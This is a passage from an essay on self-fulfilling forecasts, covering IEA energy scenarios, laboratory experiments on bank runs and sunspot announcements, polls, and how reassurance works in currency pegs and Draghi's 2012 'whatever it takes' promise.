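Conditional forecasts work best when one person or body controls the condition. A doctor who tells a patient what will happen if he keeps smoking leaves the decision to the patient, who can make it. A government choosing between policies is in nearly the same position, so Winsberg and Harvard's advice suits pandemic modelling better than bank runs.

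Even in a pandemic, though, the public hears the forecast too. When people are told how many will die without a lockdown, some stay at home whether or not the government imposes one, so the forecast affects deaths other than through the policy. Report 9 dealt with this by also making its projection conditional on people not changing their behaviour by themselves. This keeps publication from falsifying the projection, but makes it less useful to a minister, who can decide against a lockdown but can't make the public carry on as normal. Boeken and colleagues note that some Covid forecasters in Germany and Poland avoided the problem by predicting cases only over periods too short for new measures to have much effect. That approach wouldn't work for bank runs, which move too quickly.

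A single decision-maker can also face an option with more than one possible result. Suppose the forecaster is advising a government on whether to guarantee a bank's deposits. Only one forecast can come true if the government guarantees them, but two can if it doesn't. She could start a run by publicly declaring that the bank will fail without a guarantee while ministers are still discussing the guarantee.

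She can avoid this by advising the government in private. Depositors don't hear her, so she can give ministers her estimate of the background chance of a run, say 70%, without changing that chance. The ministers can then work out that depositors will take home 168 in total with a guarantee and 120.4 on average without one, and decide whether the guarantee is worth its risks. But private advice only helps if someone has the power to act on it, and the public can't check either the advice or the decision.

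Conditional forecasts can also be too slow. Ortmann cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who reports that epidemiologists sometimes had to stop setting out the consequences of each option and tell the government what to do at once. Birch thinks this can be justified in an extreme emergency. Some bank runs would surely qualify, although a forecaster who gives such advice is no longer leaving the choice to others.

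### Publishing every possible outcome

If the forecaster has to speak to the whole crowd, she could publish all the accurate forecasts together. For the bank, she would say that either 25 or 100 people will withdraw and that she isn't predicting which. This is more informative than "between 25 and 100", because depositors learn that a number in between won't last and that the bank can survive.

Readers may infer more from the list than the forecaster intends. If they treat the two outcomes as equally likely, they put the chance of a run at 50%, which is enough to start one. Suppose she adds a third outcome, in which a few nervous people withdraw but the bank survives. If readers give all three equal weight, the chance of a run falls to 33%, just below the threshold, and they leave their money in. Her choice of which outcomes to list has decided whether there is a run, although she never said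 that any of them was likely.

The order of the list could have a similar effect, because anything that makes one outcome stand out may lead depositors to it. A depositor who sees survival at the top might not read anything into the order herself but suspect that other people will take survival as the expected result. The forecaster could print half the copies in the opposite order and tell readers she has done so, so that they know they aren't all seeing the same outcome first. A label such as "central case" would still have an effect, because it would single out the same outcome in every copy.

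### The International Energy Agency's scenarios

The best-known list of this kind comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which governments created after the 1973 oil crisis to coordinate responses to supply disruptions. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* describes several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). Evans (2026) explains the three main scenarios in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief.

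| Scenario | Condition |
|---|---|
| Current Policies | Governments keep only the policies that are already in law or in force |
| Stated Policies | Governments also carry out policies that they have firmly developed but not yet brought into force |
| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | The world limits warming to 1.5°C by 2100, and the modellers work backwards to find out what that would take |

The IEA left the Current Policies Scenario out of the *Outlook* for five years and brought it back in November 2025. In this scenario, oil demand rises without peaking, from about 100 million barrels a day to 113 million by 2050, and the world warms by 2.9°C by 2100, according to the IEA's *Expanding the world we know*. In the Stated Policies Scenario, oil demand peaks around 2030. BusinessDay reported that the agency didn't rank either scenario as more likely.

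Readers still ranked the IEA's scenarios. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) describes how OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, claimed that the new edition vindicated its view that no peak was in sight. Ember, a climate think tank, said that even the Stated Policies Scenario underestimated clean technology and that people should treat it as "a floor [and] not a ceiling". The order in which the IEA listed the scenarios probably had little effect, since it wasn't consistent. The overview of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) names Stated Policies first, while the agency's definition of the scenarios starts with Current Policies. OPEC and Ember had firm opinions before they read the document, unlike depositors looking for a sign of what others will do.

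The problem with labels is harder to dismiss, because the way a condition is worded affects how likely the scenario sounds. OE Digital's column *IEA’s Bullish Oil Scenario a Wake-Up Call for Climate Action* (2025) presents the growth in oil demand as what will happen "given current government policies". Evans describes the same scenario as one in which governments everywhere abandon the plans they have laid out. Both descriptions are fair, but the scenario sounds like the normal course of events in the first and an unlikely retreat in the second. Readers can also easily miss the condition in a news report. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, wrote that the IEA "predicted under a current policies scenario" that demand would reach 113 million barrels.

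The choice of scenarios is in dispute. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, says the IEA revived the Current Policies Scenario under pressure from the Trump administration, which had accused the agency of hostility to fossil fuels. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, denied this to BusinessDay and said the reason was growing political and economic uncertainty. The timing fits both accounts, because American policy was a large part of the uncertainty.

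Critics also say that the earlier editions did damage. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* says that every scenario in the 2024 edition assumed countries would meet goals for moving away from fossil fuels, so none described the path the world was on. Killough's *Secretary Wright sends message to IEA* reports the centre's claim that investment in oil and gas fell by 30% a decade ago, partly because of IEA forecasts, and has stayed low since.

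The dates make it hard to blame the initial fall in investment on projections of a peak. A decade ago, the *Outlook* still included the Current Policies Scenario, and RTÉ dates the agency's projection of a peak this decade to Joe Biden's presidency, which began in 2021. Oil prices also collapsed between 2014 and 2016, which gave companies an obvious reason to spend less. The later projections may have helped keep investment low, but so may high interest rates, pressure from shareholders and climate policy.

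Even if the projections did discourage investment, they need not have been self-fulfilling. When companies drill less, oil becomes scarcer and more expensive. High prices encourage people to buy electric cars, which brings the peak in demand closer, but they also attract investment again by making new wells more profitable. An oil producer does well by investing when its rivals don't, so producers are more like drivers avoiding a traffic jam than depositors joining a bank run. The centre also warns that low investment could lead to shortages, but that would happen only if demand stayed high, in which case the projected peak would have been wrong.

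The argument about which scenarios to publish intensified in February 2026, when the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave the IEA a year to move away from net zero or lose the United States as a member (Reuters, *US Energy Secretary Wright pressures IEA to quit net zero agenda*, 2026). He put the chance of reaching net zero at "0.0 percent" (Free Malaysia Today, *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains*, 2026). Sophie Hermans, the Dutch minister who chaired the meeting, replied that the agency should give governments "all scenarios" so that they know the consequences of their choices.

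Hermans's answer is better if the scenarios really are conditional forecasts. A government may want to know what net zero would require even if it is unlikely, just as a patient may want to know what would happen if he gave up smoking. Wright's objection is stronger if readers take the list as a guide to what is coming. Many of them need such a guide, because the scenarios depend on the policies of almost every government in the world. Each government controls only its own policies, and an oil company controls none. A company deciding whether to drill for oil has to judge which scenario is most likely, and the IEA doesn't tell it.

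The agency kept all three scenarios in the *Outlook* it published in November 2026 and added an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to the war in the Middle East by moving away from imported fuel more quickly. Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026) reports that oil demand in this case falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, 4% below the Stated Policies Scenario's figure of just over 101 million. Using Stated Policies as the baseline in the headline makes that scenario look like the expected future, even though the agency has never labelled it a forecast.

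## Whether an announcement decides what people do

All four answers assume that an announcement can decide the outcome. If it can't, a forecaster who announces the best outcome may be wrong, and one who stays silent to avoid influencing people withholds useful information for no benefit. OPEC and Ember read the same IEA scenarios and drew opposite conclusions, so the assumption isn't safe. Economists and sociologists have tested it by making announcements to paid volunteers and online audiences and recording what they did.

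### Forecasts that carry no information

When a newspaper predicts a bank run and a run follows, it is hard to tell whether the article caused the run or the journalist had noticed that the bank was weak. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by choosing the forecasts at random. Economists call such a public announcement a sunspot. It has no bearing on fundamentals, but it can still affect what people do if they expect others to act on it.

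Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported the first direct evidence that sunspots can decide an outcome. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market with two equilibrium prices, one high and one low. Some traders earned more at the high price and others at the low one. A public announcement predicted which price would prevail. The announcement always affected the market when traders submitted their orders without seeing anyone else's, but only occasionally when they could watch bids and offers arrive.

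The announcement therefore had the most influence when traders had no other way to find out what the others were doing. This makes it harder for a forecaster to stop a bank run that has already begun, because depositors can see the queue.

The wording of an announcement matters too. Duffy and Fisher also tried announcing "sunshine" or "rain" instead of a high or low price, and traders did not use these announcements to coordinate. In a 1993 experiment by Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder, the signal was a blinking square on a screen. The researchers first had to teach participants to associate the square with real changes in the market. Prices kept moving after those changes stopped, but the participants never settled into a lasting pattern of following the square.

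Arifovic and Jiang ran a similar test with a bank in *Do Sunspots Matter?* (2014). Eighteen groups of ten people played 50 paid rounds each. In every round, each person had one unit in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. The bank paid the withdrawers a fixed amount, doubled the rest and divided it among those who waited. If too many people withdrew, those who waited got nothing.

The fixed payment varied between groups, which changed how many people had to wait for waiting to pay as much as withdrawing. Before each round, participants saw one of two forecasts. When the tipping point was three withdrawals, for example, the forecast was either that three or more people would withdraw or that three or fewer would. Participants were told in the instructions that the forecasts were random and that the experimenter knew no more than they did about what would happen.

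| People who must wait for waiting to pay as well | Payment for withdrawing | Average withdrawals after a forecast of few | Average withdrawals after a forecast of many | Groups that followed the forecasts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.11 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 of 6 |
| 7 of 10 | 1.54 | 3.30 | 8.39 | 4 of 6 |
| 9 of 10 | 1.82 | 8.09 | 8.78 | 0 of 6 |

With a payment of 1.54, the forecasts had a large effect. In the four groups that followed them throughout, withdrawals averaged 0.4 to 2.1 after a forecast of few withdrawals and 7.8 to 8.5 after a forecast of many. Everyone got 2 if all ten waited and 1 if all ten withdrew, so a random message could cost people about half their earnings. The other two groups followed the forecasts at first, but too few people went back to waiting after a forecast of few withdrawals. These groups stopped responding to the forecasts after about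 20 rounds in one and 26 in the other, and most people then withdrew whatever the forecast.

The last row shows that announcing the best outcome can fail. Survival was an equilibrium there too, and everyone would have doubled their money if they had all believed the forecast of few withdrawals. But about eight in ten withdrew, and the bank ran out of money in 92% of the rounds with a reassuring forecast. When it did, anyone who had trusted the forecast lost their deposit. A forecaster therefore has to know whether people will believe a forecast, as well as whether it would come true if they did.

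Arifovic, Jiang and Xu (2011), in *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures*, had already tested the same game without announcements. According to Arifovic and Jiang's summary, groups avoided runs if half or fewer of the depositors had to wait, and ended in runs if 80% or more had to. At 60% and 70%, some groups had runs and others didn't. *Sunspots in Global Games* concludes more generally that people can come to follow random announcements in games where different groups would probably reach different equilibria without them.

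In Diamond's bank with 100 depositors, the 75 patient ones gain by waiting only if at least 44 of them, or about 59%, wait. If they behaved like the people in these experiments, the bank would be at the edge of the range in which forecasts have the most influence. A bank that promised less for early withdrawal might survive without a forecast.

Random announcements have also worked outside banking. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) created a small artificial economy in which firms became more productive when other firms employed more people. Some groups coordinated by following the announcements, while others settled permanently into high or low employment.

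### Why large groups are harder to steer

Ten people in a laboratory don't represent a bank's customers well. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to play the bank game, most of them in groups of about 80 to 90. Standard theories of which equilibrium people will choose predicted the same outcome for ten players as for a hundred.

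Withdrawing paid either 1.54 or 1.33. For waiting to pay as much, 70% of the group had to wait at the higher payment and half at the lower. The random forecasts either had a one-half chance of changing each round or tended to stay the same for several rounds. The table shows what at least 80% of each group was doing by the last ten of the 50 paid rounds.

| Payment and forecasts | Groups of 10 | Large groups |
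|---|---|---|
| 1.54, forecasts change often | 3 ran, 2 followed the forecasts, 1 waited | 4 ran |
| 1.54, forecasts change rarely | 4 waited, 2 ran | 4 ran |
| 1.33, forecasts change rarely | 6 waited | 4 waited |

No large group settled on following the forecasts. One, with 84 people, mostly followed the first few changes in the forecast. But after a reassuring forecast in round 39, too few people went back to waiting, and the group ended in a run.

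The first paid round is closer to the situation of a forecaster who makes a single announcement about a bank. At a payment of 1.54, some groups began with a forecast of many withdrawals and others with a forecast of few. In the large groups, 64% of people withdrew after a forecast of many withdrawals and 31% after a forecast of few. In the groups of ten, 68% and 23% did. The payoffs were the same, and everyone knew the forecast was random, so the forecast itself appears to have changed what at least a third of people did.

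But the tipping point was 30%, and the reassuring forecast brought withdrawals in the large groups down to almost exactly that level, so people who waited did no better on average than people who withdrew. In the second paid round, 18% of people in the large groups switched from waiting to withdrawing, compared with 10% in the small groups. A run can therefore still happen when a forecast persuades most people.

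Arifovic and colleagues suggest two reasons for the effect of size. The first is that people in large groups may be less sure what the others will do. Between 16% and 22% of those in the large groups with the higher payment said afterwards that their strategy was to withdraw at first because it was safer, and hardly anyone in the small groups said so. The second is that waiting as a signal to the others is more worthwhile in a small group, since one person shifts the total by ten percentage points in a group of ten but by only about one point in a group of ninety. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

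The later experiment's results for small groups also weaken the earlier finding. In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, four of six groups followed the forecasts when the payment was 1.54 and the forecasts rarely changed. With the same payment and the same kind of forecasts, none of the six groups of ten in the later experiment settled on following them. If groups that saw more changeable forecasts are included, six of 18 groups of ten settled on following the forecasts across the two studies. That is too few groups to estimate a precise rate reliably.

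The experiments could understate or overstate a real forecaster's influence. They understate it in that participants knew the forecasts were random, whereas depositors may think a forecaster knows something they don't. In *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017) gave 40 people a game in which inflating a virtual balloon earned money but risked bursting it. Messages predicting better or worse odds changed how far people inflated the balloon, and the effect lasted even though the odds never systematically changed. No participant's payoff depended on what the others did, so the messages must have worked by changing people's views of the game.

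On the other hand, the forecasts in the laboratory had advantages that a real forecast wouldn't have. In both bank experiments, participants first practised for six rounds in which most of the simulated depositors acted as forecast. There was only one forecaster, and everyone saw the message at the same moment. Each deposit was also worth only ten US cents in the first experiment and 25 euro cents in the second, and people with their savings at risk may be quicker to choose the safe option.

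### Recommendations that people ignore

A recommendation is an open proposal about what everyone should do, so people may judge it by whether the proposed outcome is good. In 1992, John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio tested this by having an outside party publicly recommend an equilibrium in various coordination games. Players generally followed the recommendation when the equilibria paid equally well, since it let them coordinate without giving up a better payoff. They were much less willing to follow it when another equilibrium paid everyone more.

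This makes it puzzling that so many people in the bank experiments withdrew when a run was forecast. The most likely explanation is that withdrawing was safe for the individual, though bad for the group. Someone who withdrew was sure of at least 1, whatever the others did, but someone who waited could lose everything. So people had enough reason to withdraw if they merely suspected that others would act on the forecast.

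A forecaster who wants a good outcome may therefore do better to recommend it than to predict it, provided the good outcome isn't much riskier than the bad one. If she recommends it, she also doesn't have to claim to know what people will do. But a recommendation won't help much if the depositors already agree that everyone should wait and doubt only whether the others will.

### Polls and divided majorities

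An announcement can also help people coordinate by showing them what the others intend. Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson, Thomas Rietz and Robert Weber tested this with opinion polls in 1993. They created electorates of 14 voters and paid each voter according to who won. Eight voters liked two similar candidates but were evenly split over which they preferred. The other six wanted a third candidate, whom the eight disliked.

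If everyone votes for their favourite, the third candidate wins by six votes to four and four, although a majority prefers either of the others. The eight voters in that majority can prevent this by all voting for the same candidate, but they have to know which one. Without a poll or any shared history of earlier elections, they had no obvious way to choose.

Polls held before the vote significantly reduced how often the disliked candidate won. Voters in the majority could see which of their two candidates was ahead and unite behind that one. The same voters took part in several elections, and past results also helped them coordinate. In a series of elections with polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning.

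The majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot usually won. The order was unrelated to how good the candidates were, but it gave voters a way to coordinate when the two were otherwise evenly matched. So the order in which a forecaster lists possible outcomes may well matter. The experimental voters had an easier task than real ones because they knew how many people held each set of preferences, and could therefore work out that the majority was splitting its vote.

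### False popularity in a music market

People may also follow an announcement because they take it as evidence of quality. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, studied this in an online market where 12,207 participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. After measuring how popular each of the 48 songs was, they showed some later participants the download counts in reverse, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular and vice versa.

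For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that had gained from the reversal kept attracting downloads, and those that had lost from it stayed behind. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the reversed ranking as a whole was not self-fulfilling. The reversal also weakened the link between how appealing a song was and how often people downloaded it. Total downloads fell, perhaps because people were spending their time on songs they liked less.

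*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how the best option can recover. Even if many people choose whatever is most popular, others choose what they think is best. Their choices make the better option look more popular, which leads more people to choose it, and it may eventually overtake its rival.

Whether an announcement decides what people do depends on the response function. Suppose listeners choose between two songs, and each batch of listeners sees only the choices of the batch before. If the weaker song appears to have a share x of downloads, a share 0.2 + 0.5x of the next batch choose it. The only fixed point is then 40%. If the first batch is shown a false figure of 90%, 65% of them choose the weaker song, then about 53% of the second batch, 46% of the third, and so on toward 40%. The better song recovers because any change in the share shown changes the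 next batch's share by only half as much.

In a second example, listeners respond as the patient did to the placebo, so the next share is 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³). Starting from the same false figure, the weaker song gets 88% of the first batch and settles at about 85%. If the experimenters had published the true figures, which started below 50%, its share would have fallen to about 15%. Most songs in the experiment behaved more like the songs in this example, but the best songs behaved more like the one that recovered in the first.

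The experiment supports only part of the case for choosing an outcome by announcing it. A song doesn't become better because other people have downloaded it, although some listeners may enjoy hearing what everyone else hears. The false counts mainly misled people about which songs were worth trying. A forecaster who announced only forecasts that would be accurate could not have published these counts, because they were false claims about past downloads and announcing them could not make them true. But someone who saw only the later charts would have found little sign of the deception, because most of the false popularity had become real by then.

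### Forecasters who contradict each other

In all these experiments, people heard one announcement at a time, but a bank's customers may hear several. Dietmar Fehr, Frank Heinemann and Aniol Llorente-Saguer studied competing signals in a game in which two players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and both earned more the closer their numbers were. Any number was equally good if both chose it, but 50 was the safest choice for a player who had no idea what the other would choose.

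When both players saw the same random signal, they learned to follow it even though it carried no information about the payoffs. When both saw two public signals, they tended to choose the average, so they followed the signals if the two agreed and went back to 50 if one pointed to 0 and the other to 100. Private signals, which each player saw alone, could also influence the players if they usually matched, but had less effect when they matched less often. An announcement is therefore more useful for coordination if people can count on others having heard the same one.

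Taking the average worked in this game because 50 was an equilibrium. Diamond's bank has no stable outcome between survival and a run. If one forecaster announces 25 withdrawals and another announces 100, a patient depositor who takes the average expects 62.5, which is above the tipping point of 56.25, so he withdraws. If he instead assumes that one of the two forecasts is right, he waits only if he thinks the reassuring one has more than about a 65% chance of being right. So when two equally trusted forecasters contradict each other in this way, patient depositors withdraw and the pessimistic forecast comes true.

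Forecasters may also disagree about fundamentals. *Speculative Attacks with Multiple Sources of Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2005) analyzes the consequences for a currency peg. In the model, the central bank gives up the peg if the share of traders who attack it exceeds θ, a measure of the peg's strength. If θ is below 0, the peg falls even if nobody attacks, and if θ is 1 or more, it survives even if everyone does. If traders know that θ is between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which they all attack and another in which none do.

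Suppose traders don't know θ but have read two published estimates of it. They disagree about which source is more reliable, so each weights the estimates differently, and their weighted averages are spread evenly between the two estimates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a successful attack pays twice what it costs. A trader will then attack if her average is lower than the share of traders she expects to attack.

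With estimates of 0.3 and 0.7, all the averages are between 0 and 1, and both equilibria remain. If the first source instead publishes −0.2, only one remains, as the traders can work out:

1. About 22% of traders have an average below 0. They expect the peg to fall even if nobody else attacks, so they attack.
2. Knowing this, traders with an average below 0.22 attack too, which brings the share to 47%.
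3. Traders with an average below 0.47 now join them, and the share rises to 74%.
4. No trader's average is above 0.7, so the rest attack as well.

By the same reasoning, estimates of 0.3 and 1.2 leave only the equilibrium in which nobody attacks. With estimates of −0.5 and 1.5, half the traders attack, and the peg survives only if θ is at least one half. In this two-source example, there is a choice between equilibria only if both estimates are moderate, so one extreme estimate can take away the choice that the other source would have had alone.

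This result depends on the traders disagreeing about reliability. If they all gave equal weight to −0.2 and 0.7, they would arrive at 0.25, and both equilibria would return. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that a central bank can make self-fulfilling attacks less likely by publishing several imprecise figures without revealing which are the most reliable. Doing so may reduce the danger of panic, but it also makes the figures harder for the public to judge. A forecaster with a well-known record of accuracy has the opposite effect, because people can agree on how much weight to give her forecasts.

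The result also depends on how traders' opinions are distributed. The example assumes that opinions about two sources are evenly spread and that everyone knows this. If most traders give the two sources similar weights, there can again be several equilibria, even when one estimate is below 0 and the other above 1. With three sources and evenly spread opinions, a gap of more than 2 between the highest and lowest estimates guarantees a single equilibrium. These results come from a model, and the experiments with competing signals didn't test them because those signals contained no information about fundamentals.

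### When a forecaster can expect to choose

An announcement is most likely to decide the outcome if people know that they have all heard it, can tell what it means for their own choice, hear no rival forecast, and face payoffs that don't strongly favour one choice. A forecast of a run is usually more likely to decide the outcome than a reassurance, because withdrawing is the safe choice and, as in Diamond's bank, more people may have to believe a reassurance for it to come true.

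The forecaster's decision changes if her announcement only partly determines what depositors do. Suppose the background chance of a run is 70%, and the bank will survive with probability s if she says outright that it will survive. Depositors then take home 100 + 68s on average, compared with 120.4 if she says nothing, so the announcement helps if s is above 30%. However, if she thinks s is 60%, she can't honestly say that the bank will survive. If she announces the 60% figure instead, the implied 40% chance of a run is enough to make depositors run.

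If a flat reassurance works between 30% and 65% of the time, it therefore helps on average only because she claims more confidence than she has. If it works more than 65% of the time, she can state her true estimate and still keep depositors calm, provided they believe her. The case for announcing the best outcome began with the claim that she could do so honestly, and that claim is reliable only if her influence is strong.

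If the forecaster's influence is weak, changing the payoffs may work better. When the experimental bank cut its payment for withdrawing from 1.54 to 1.33, all four large groups settled on waiting, even in rounds when at least half of them were forecast to withdraw.

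## When reassurance is believed, in currency pegs and central banking

Everyone knows that finance ministers and central bankers have to sound confident in a crisis. A minister who announces that the currency will keep its value would probably say so even if she doubted it, because admitting the doubt might start a panic. The volunteers in the bank experiments knew that the forecasts were random, so they had no reason to suspect that the forecaster favoured either outcome. A forecaster known to want the good outcome is harder to believe. Economists have studied this problem most closely for currency pegs, which a central bank maintains by using its reserves of foreign currency to buy its own currency from anyone who wants to sell.

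### How large the reserves have to be

Maurice Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, imagines two traders who each hold 6 units of the local currency. Selling it costs a trader 1. If the reserves run out, the government devalues, and foreign currency becomes 50% dearer. (The local currency therefore loses a third of its value, not half.)

Suppose the reserves are 10. If one trader sells alone, the central bank pays out 6, has 4 left and keeps the peg, so the trader spends 1 on selling and gains nothing. If both sell, they ask for 12 but the central bank has only 10, so each gets 5. After the devaluation, those 5 units of foreign currency are worth 7.5 in local currency. Each trader gains 2.5, or 1.5 after the cost of selling.

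| Reserves of 10 | The other trader holds | The other trader sells |
|---|---|---|
| This trader holds | 0 | 0 |
| This trader sells | −1 | 1.5 |

If each trader expects the other to hold, both hold and the peg survives, but if each expects the other to sell, both sell and it falls. A trader who thinks the other will sell with probability p expects a payoff of 1.5p − (1 − p) from selling, so she sells if p is above 40%. A reassurance can save the peg only if it brings that estimate below 40%.

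Different reserves change the game.

| Reserves | If one trader sells | If both sell | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the seller gains 2 | each gains 0.5 | the peg falls |
| 10 | the seller loses 1 | each gains 1.5 | either |
| 20 | the seller loses 1 | each loses 1 | the peg holds |

With reserves of 6, one trader can break the peg alone, and selling is profitable whatever the other trader does, so a forecast that the peg will hold is false. With reserves of 20, the peg survives even if both traders sell, so the same forecast is true but unnecessary. Reassurance can decide the outcome only in the middle range, with reserves of more than 6 but no more than 12. Angeletos (2013), in *Crises and Multiple Equilibria*, finds the same three ranges for a bank, depending on how much ready cash it has. A central bank with reserves of 10 could leave the middle range by borrowing 3 more,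 and the peg would then hold whether or not anyone believed the bank's forecasts.

Unlike bank depositors, who all lose from a run, traders who attack a peg together make a profit, at the expense of the public whose central bank sold them foreign currency too cheaply. Chamley (2012) calls a fixed exchange rate "an open invitation to a stag hunt", a game in which hunters catch the stag only if they act together. The minister is therefore asking each trader to give up a gain of 1.5. They will do so only if each doubts that the other will attack, and they would welcome a rival forecaster who predicted a collapse.

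### Whether the government wants to hold on

A government with plenty of reserves may still give up a peg. It can raise interest rates to persuade people to hold its currency, but high rates hurt borrowers and put people out of work. Obstfeld's main model is about this harm, which traders try to judge when they decide whether an attack will succeed.

*Currency Crisis Models* (Danielsson, 2013) presents a version in which the government compares the loss from defending the peg with the loss from abandoning it. As a made-up example, suppose the currency is overvalued by g%. If people expect the peg to last, the loss from defending it is g². If they expect a devaluation of g%, they demand higher interest to hold the currency, and that loss rises to (2g)². Abandoning the peg brings a loss of 36 through reduced credibility and political embarrassment.

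The government defends the peg if the currency is overvalued by less than 3% (g < 3) and gives it up if the figure is above 6%, whatever people expect. In between, it does what people expect. At 4%, for example, the government's loss from defending the peg is 16 if people expect the peg to last and 64 if they don't, so a forecast of either outcome comes true if people believe it. High unemployment makes high interest rates more painful, so it may move a government into this range, or above it, even if the government has lost none of its reserves.

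Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied the pound to the German mark, shows that reassurance can achieve little when traders doubt a government will accept the economic harm of defending its currency. The prime minister, John Major, publicly rejected devaluation on 10 September 1992. Six days later, the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, which never took effect. Danielsson recounts that the selling continued and the pound left the mechanism that evening, at an eventual cost of £3.3 billion. Traders probably saw that no British government would keep rates at 15% for long with the country in recession.

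It isn't clear how many such crises were in the middle range. Danielsson points out that most attacks come after the fundamentals have already deteriorated, that the weakest countries in the mechanism fell first, and that economists have no convincing theory of why a market switches from one equilibrium to the other. But some of the currencies traders attacked were not obviously overvalued. In August 1993, governments widened the permitted range for most currencies from 2.25% to 15% either side of the central rate, so the French franc could have fallen a long way. Two years later it was still close to its old limit, as were the Belgian franc and the Danish krone. This suggests that these currencies were weak enough to attack but not so weak that they had to fall, although it isn't proof, because their governments had worked to keep them near the old limit.

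### What constant reassurance costs

An official who always reassures depositors will sometimes reassure them about a bank that can't be saved. Depositors can't tell which bank that is, so whether they should listen depends on how common such banks are. Suppose that the sound banks are like the one with 100 depositors, and that at an insolvent bank those who wait get nothing while those who run get 1 on average. By Diamond's figures, a patient depositor who follows the reassurance gains 0.53 at a sound bank and loses 1 at an insolvent one. The depositor therefore gains on average as long as fewer than about 35% of the banks covered by the reassurance are insolvent. This is the same threshold as in a run, because the stakes are the same.

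The figure is slightly too high. If everyone else trusts the official, there is no queue at the insolvent bank, and anyone who withdraws gets the full 1.28. Waiting then costs 1.28 instead of 1, which lowers the limit to about 29%.

Suppose that 100 banks face runs unless someone reassures their depositors, and that 20 of them are insolvent. If the official reassures all 100, depositors believe her. The 80 sound banks survive, and the depositors at each share 168 instead of the 100 they would have shared in a run. At each of the 20 insolvent banks, the 25 depositors who need cash early share 32 and the 75 patient ones get nothing, whereas in a run all of them would have shared 100. Depositors therefore gain 68 at each sound bank and lose 68 at each insolvent one. Overall they are 4,080 better off, but 1,500 patient depositors lose all their savings because they trusted her.

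If 40 of the 100 banks are insolvent, depositors ignore the official's reassurance and the 60 sound banks fail too. Depositors as a group would still gain by following her, since most of the banks are sound, but each does better by withdrawing. She can become believable again by leaving some of the insolvent banks out of her reassurance. If she leaves out 16, then 24 of the remaining 84 are insolvent, or 28.6%, which is just below the stricter limit. A cynical official would stop there and mislead depositors at those 24 banks, because they would believe her. An official who made only accurate forecasts would leave out all 40, provided she could identify them.

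For a currency, repeated reassurance can also make the eventual devaluation more damaging. Companies that believe the peg will last have little reason to insure themselves against its collapse. Pathak and Tirole argue that the government can't easily encourage them to insure, because by helping residents prepare for a devaluation it would admit that the currency is overvalued and undo the signal it sends by defending the peg. They begin with a remark by the Mexican president José López Portillo: "The president who devalues is devalued." A president who believes this has a strong motive to promise stability for too long, and traders know about that motive.

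### Forecasts and commitments

"The bank will survive" can mean that the speaker expects it to survive or that she will make sure it does. In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago named a similar distinction in central banks' announcements about future interest rates. A "Delphic" statement, named after the oracle at Delphi, forecasts the economy and the policy likely to follow. An "Odyssean" statement commits the central bank to a future action, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

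For example, a central bank that expects a weak economy might forecast that interest rates will stay low for two years. If the economy recovers sooner, the bank can raise rates without breaking a promise. If it had promised to keep them low for two years, it would have to do so even if it wanted to raise them.

When an official is known to want the good outcome, people doubt her forecasts, since she would like them to be optimistic. But the same preference can make her commitments more believable, because someone who badly wants a bank to survive is more likely to pay to rescue it. Depositors then need to judge whether she has enough money and will still be willing to spend it when the time comes. An independent forecaster has no money to spend, so she can only make forecasts.

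### Mario Draghi's promise

The best-known successful reassurance of recent times came from Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank (ECB). In July 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italy would default on their debts or leave the euro. Spain was paying more than 7.5% a year to borrow for ten years, and Italy about 6.5%.

Government debt can have two equilibria because lenders who fear a default demand more interest, which makes a default more likely. The economist Guillermo Calvo worked this out in 1988, and Angeletos explains it in his lecture notes. Suppose a government has to borrow 100 for a year, lenders want to get back 102 on average, and a default would cost them a tenth of what they are owed. The government will owe 102 if lenders expect it to repay in full, but 113 if they expect it to default, because nine-tenths of 113 is about 102. A government that can afford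 to repay at most 106 will pay in full if lenders trust it and default if they don't.

Suppose the central bank promises to buy the government's bonds whenever the interest rate rises above 4%. The government will then never owe more than 104, so it can always repay. Lenders who realise this will accept 102, and the central bank won't have to buy anything. The promise doesn't help a government that can afford only 101, which will default even at the lowest rate.

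On 26 July, at an investment conference in London, Draghi said that within its mandate the ECB was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. He followed this commitment with a forecast: "And believe me, it will be enough." Ten-year rates fell at once in both countries. Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury secretary, later recalled that Draghi had no plan at that point. On 2 August Draghi announced that the ECB might buy bonds but gave few details, and Spain's ten-year rate went back above 7%.

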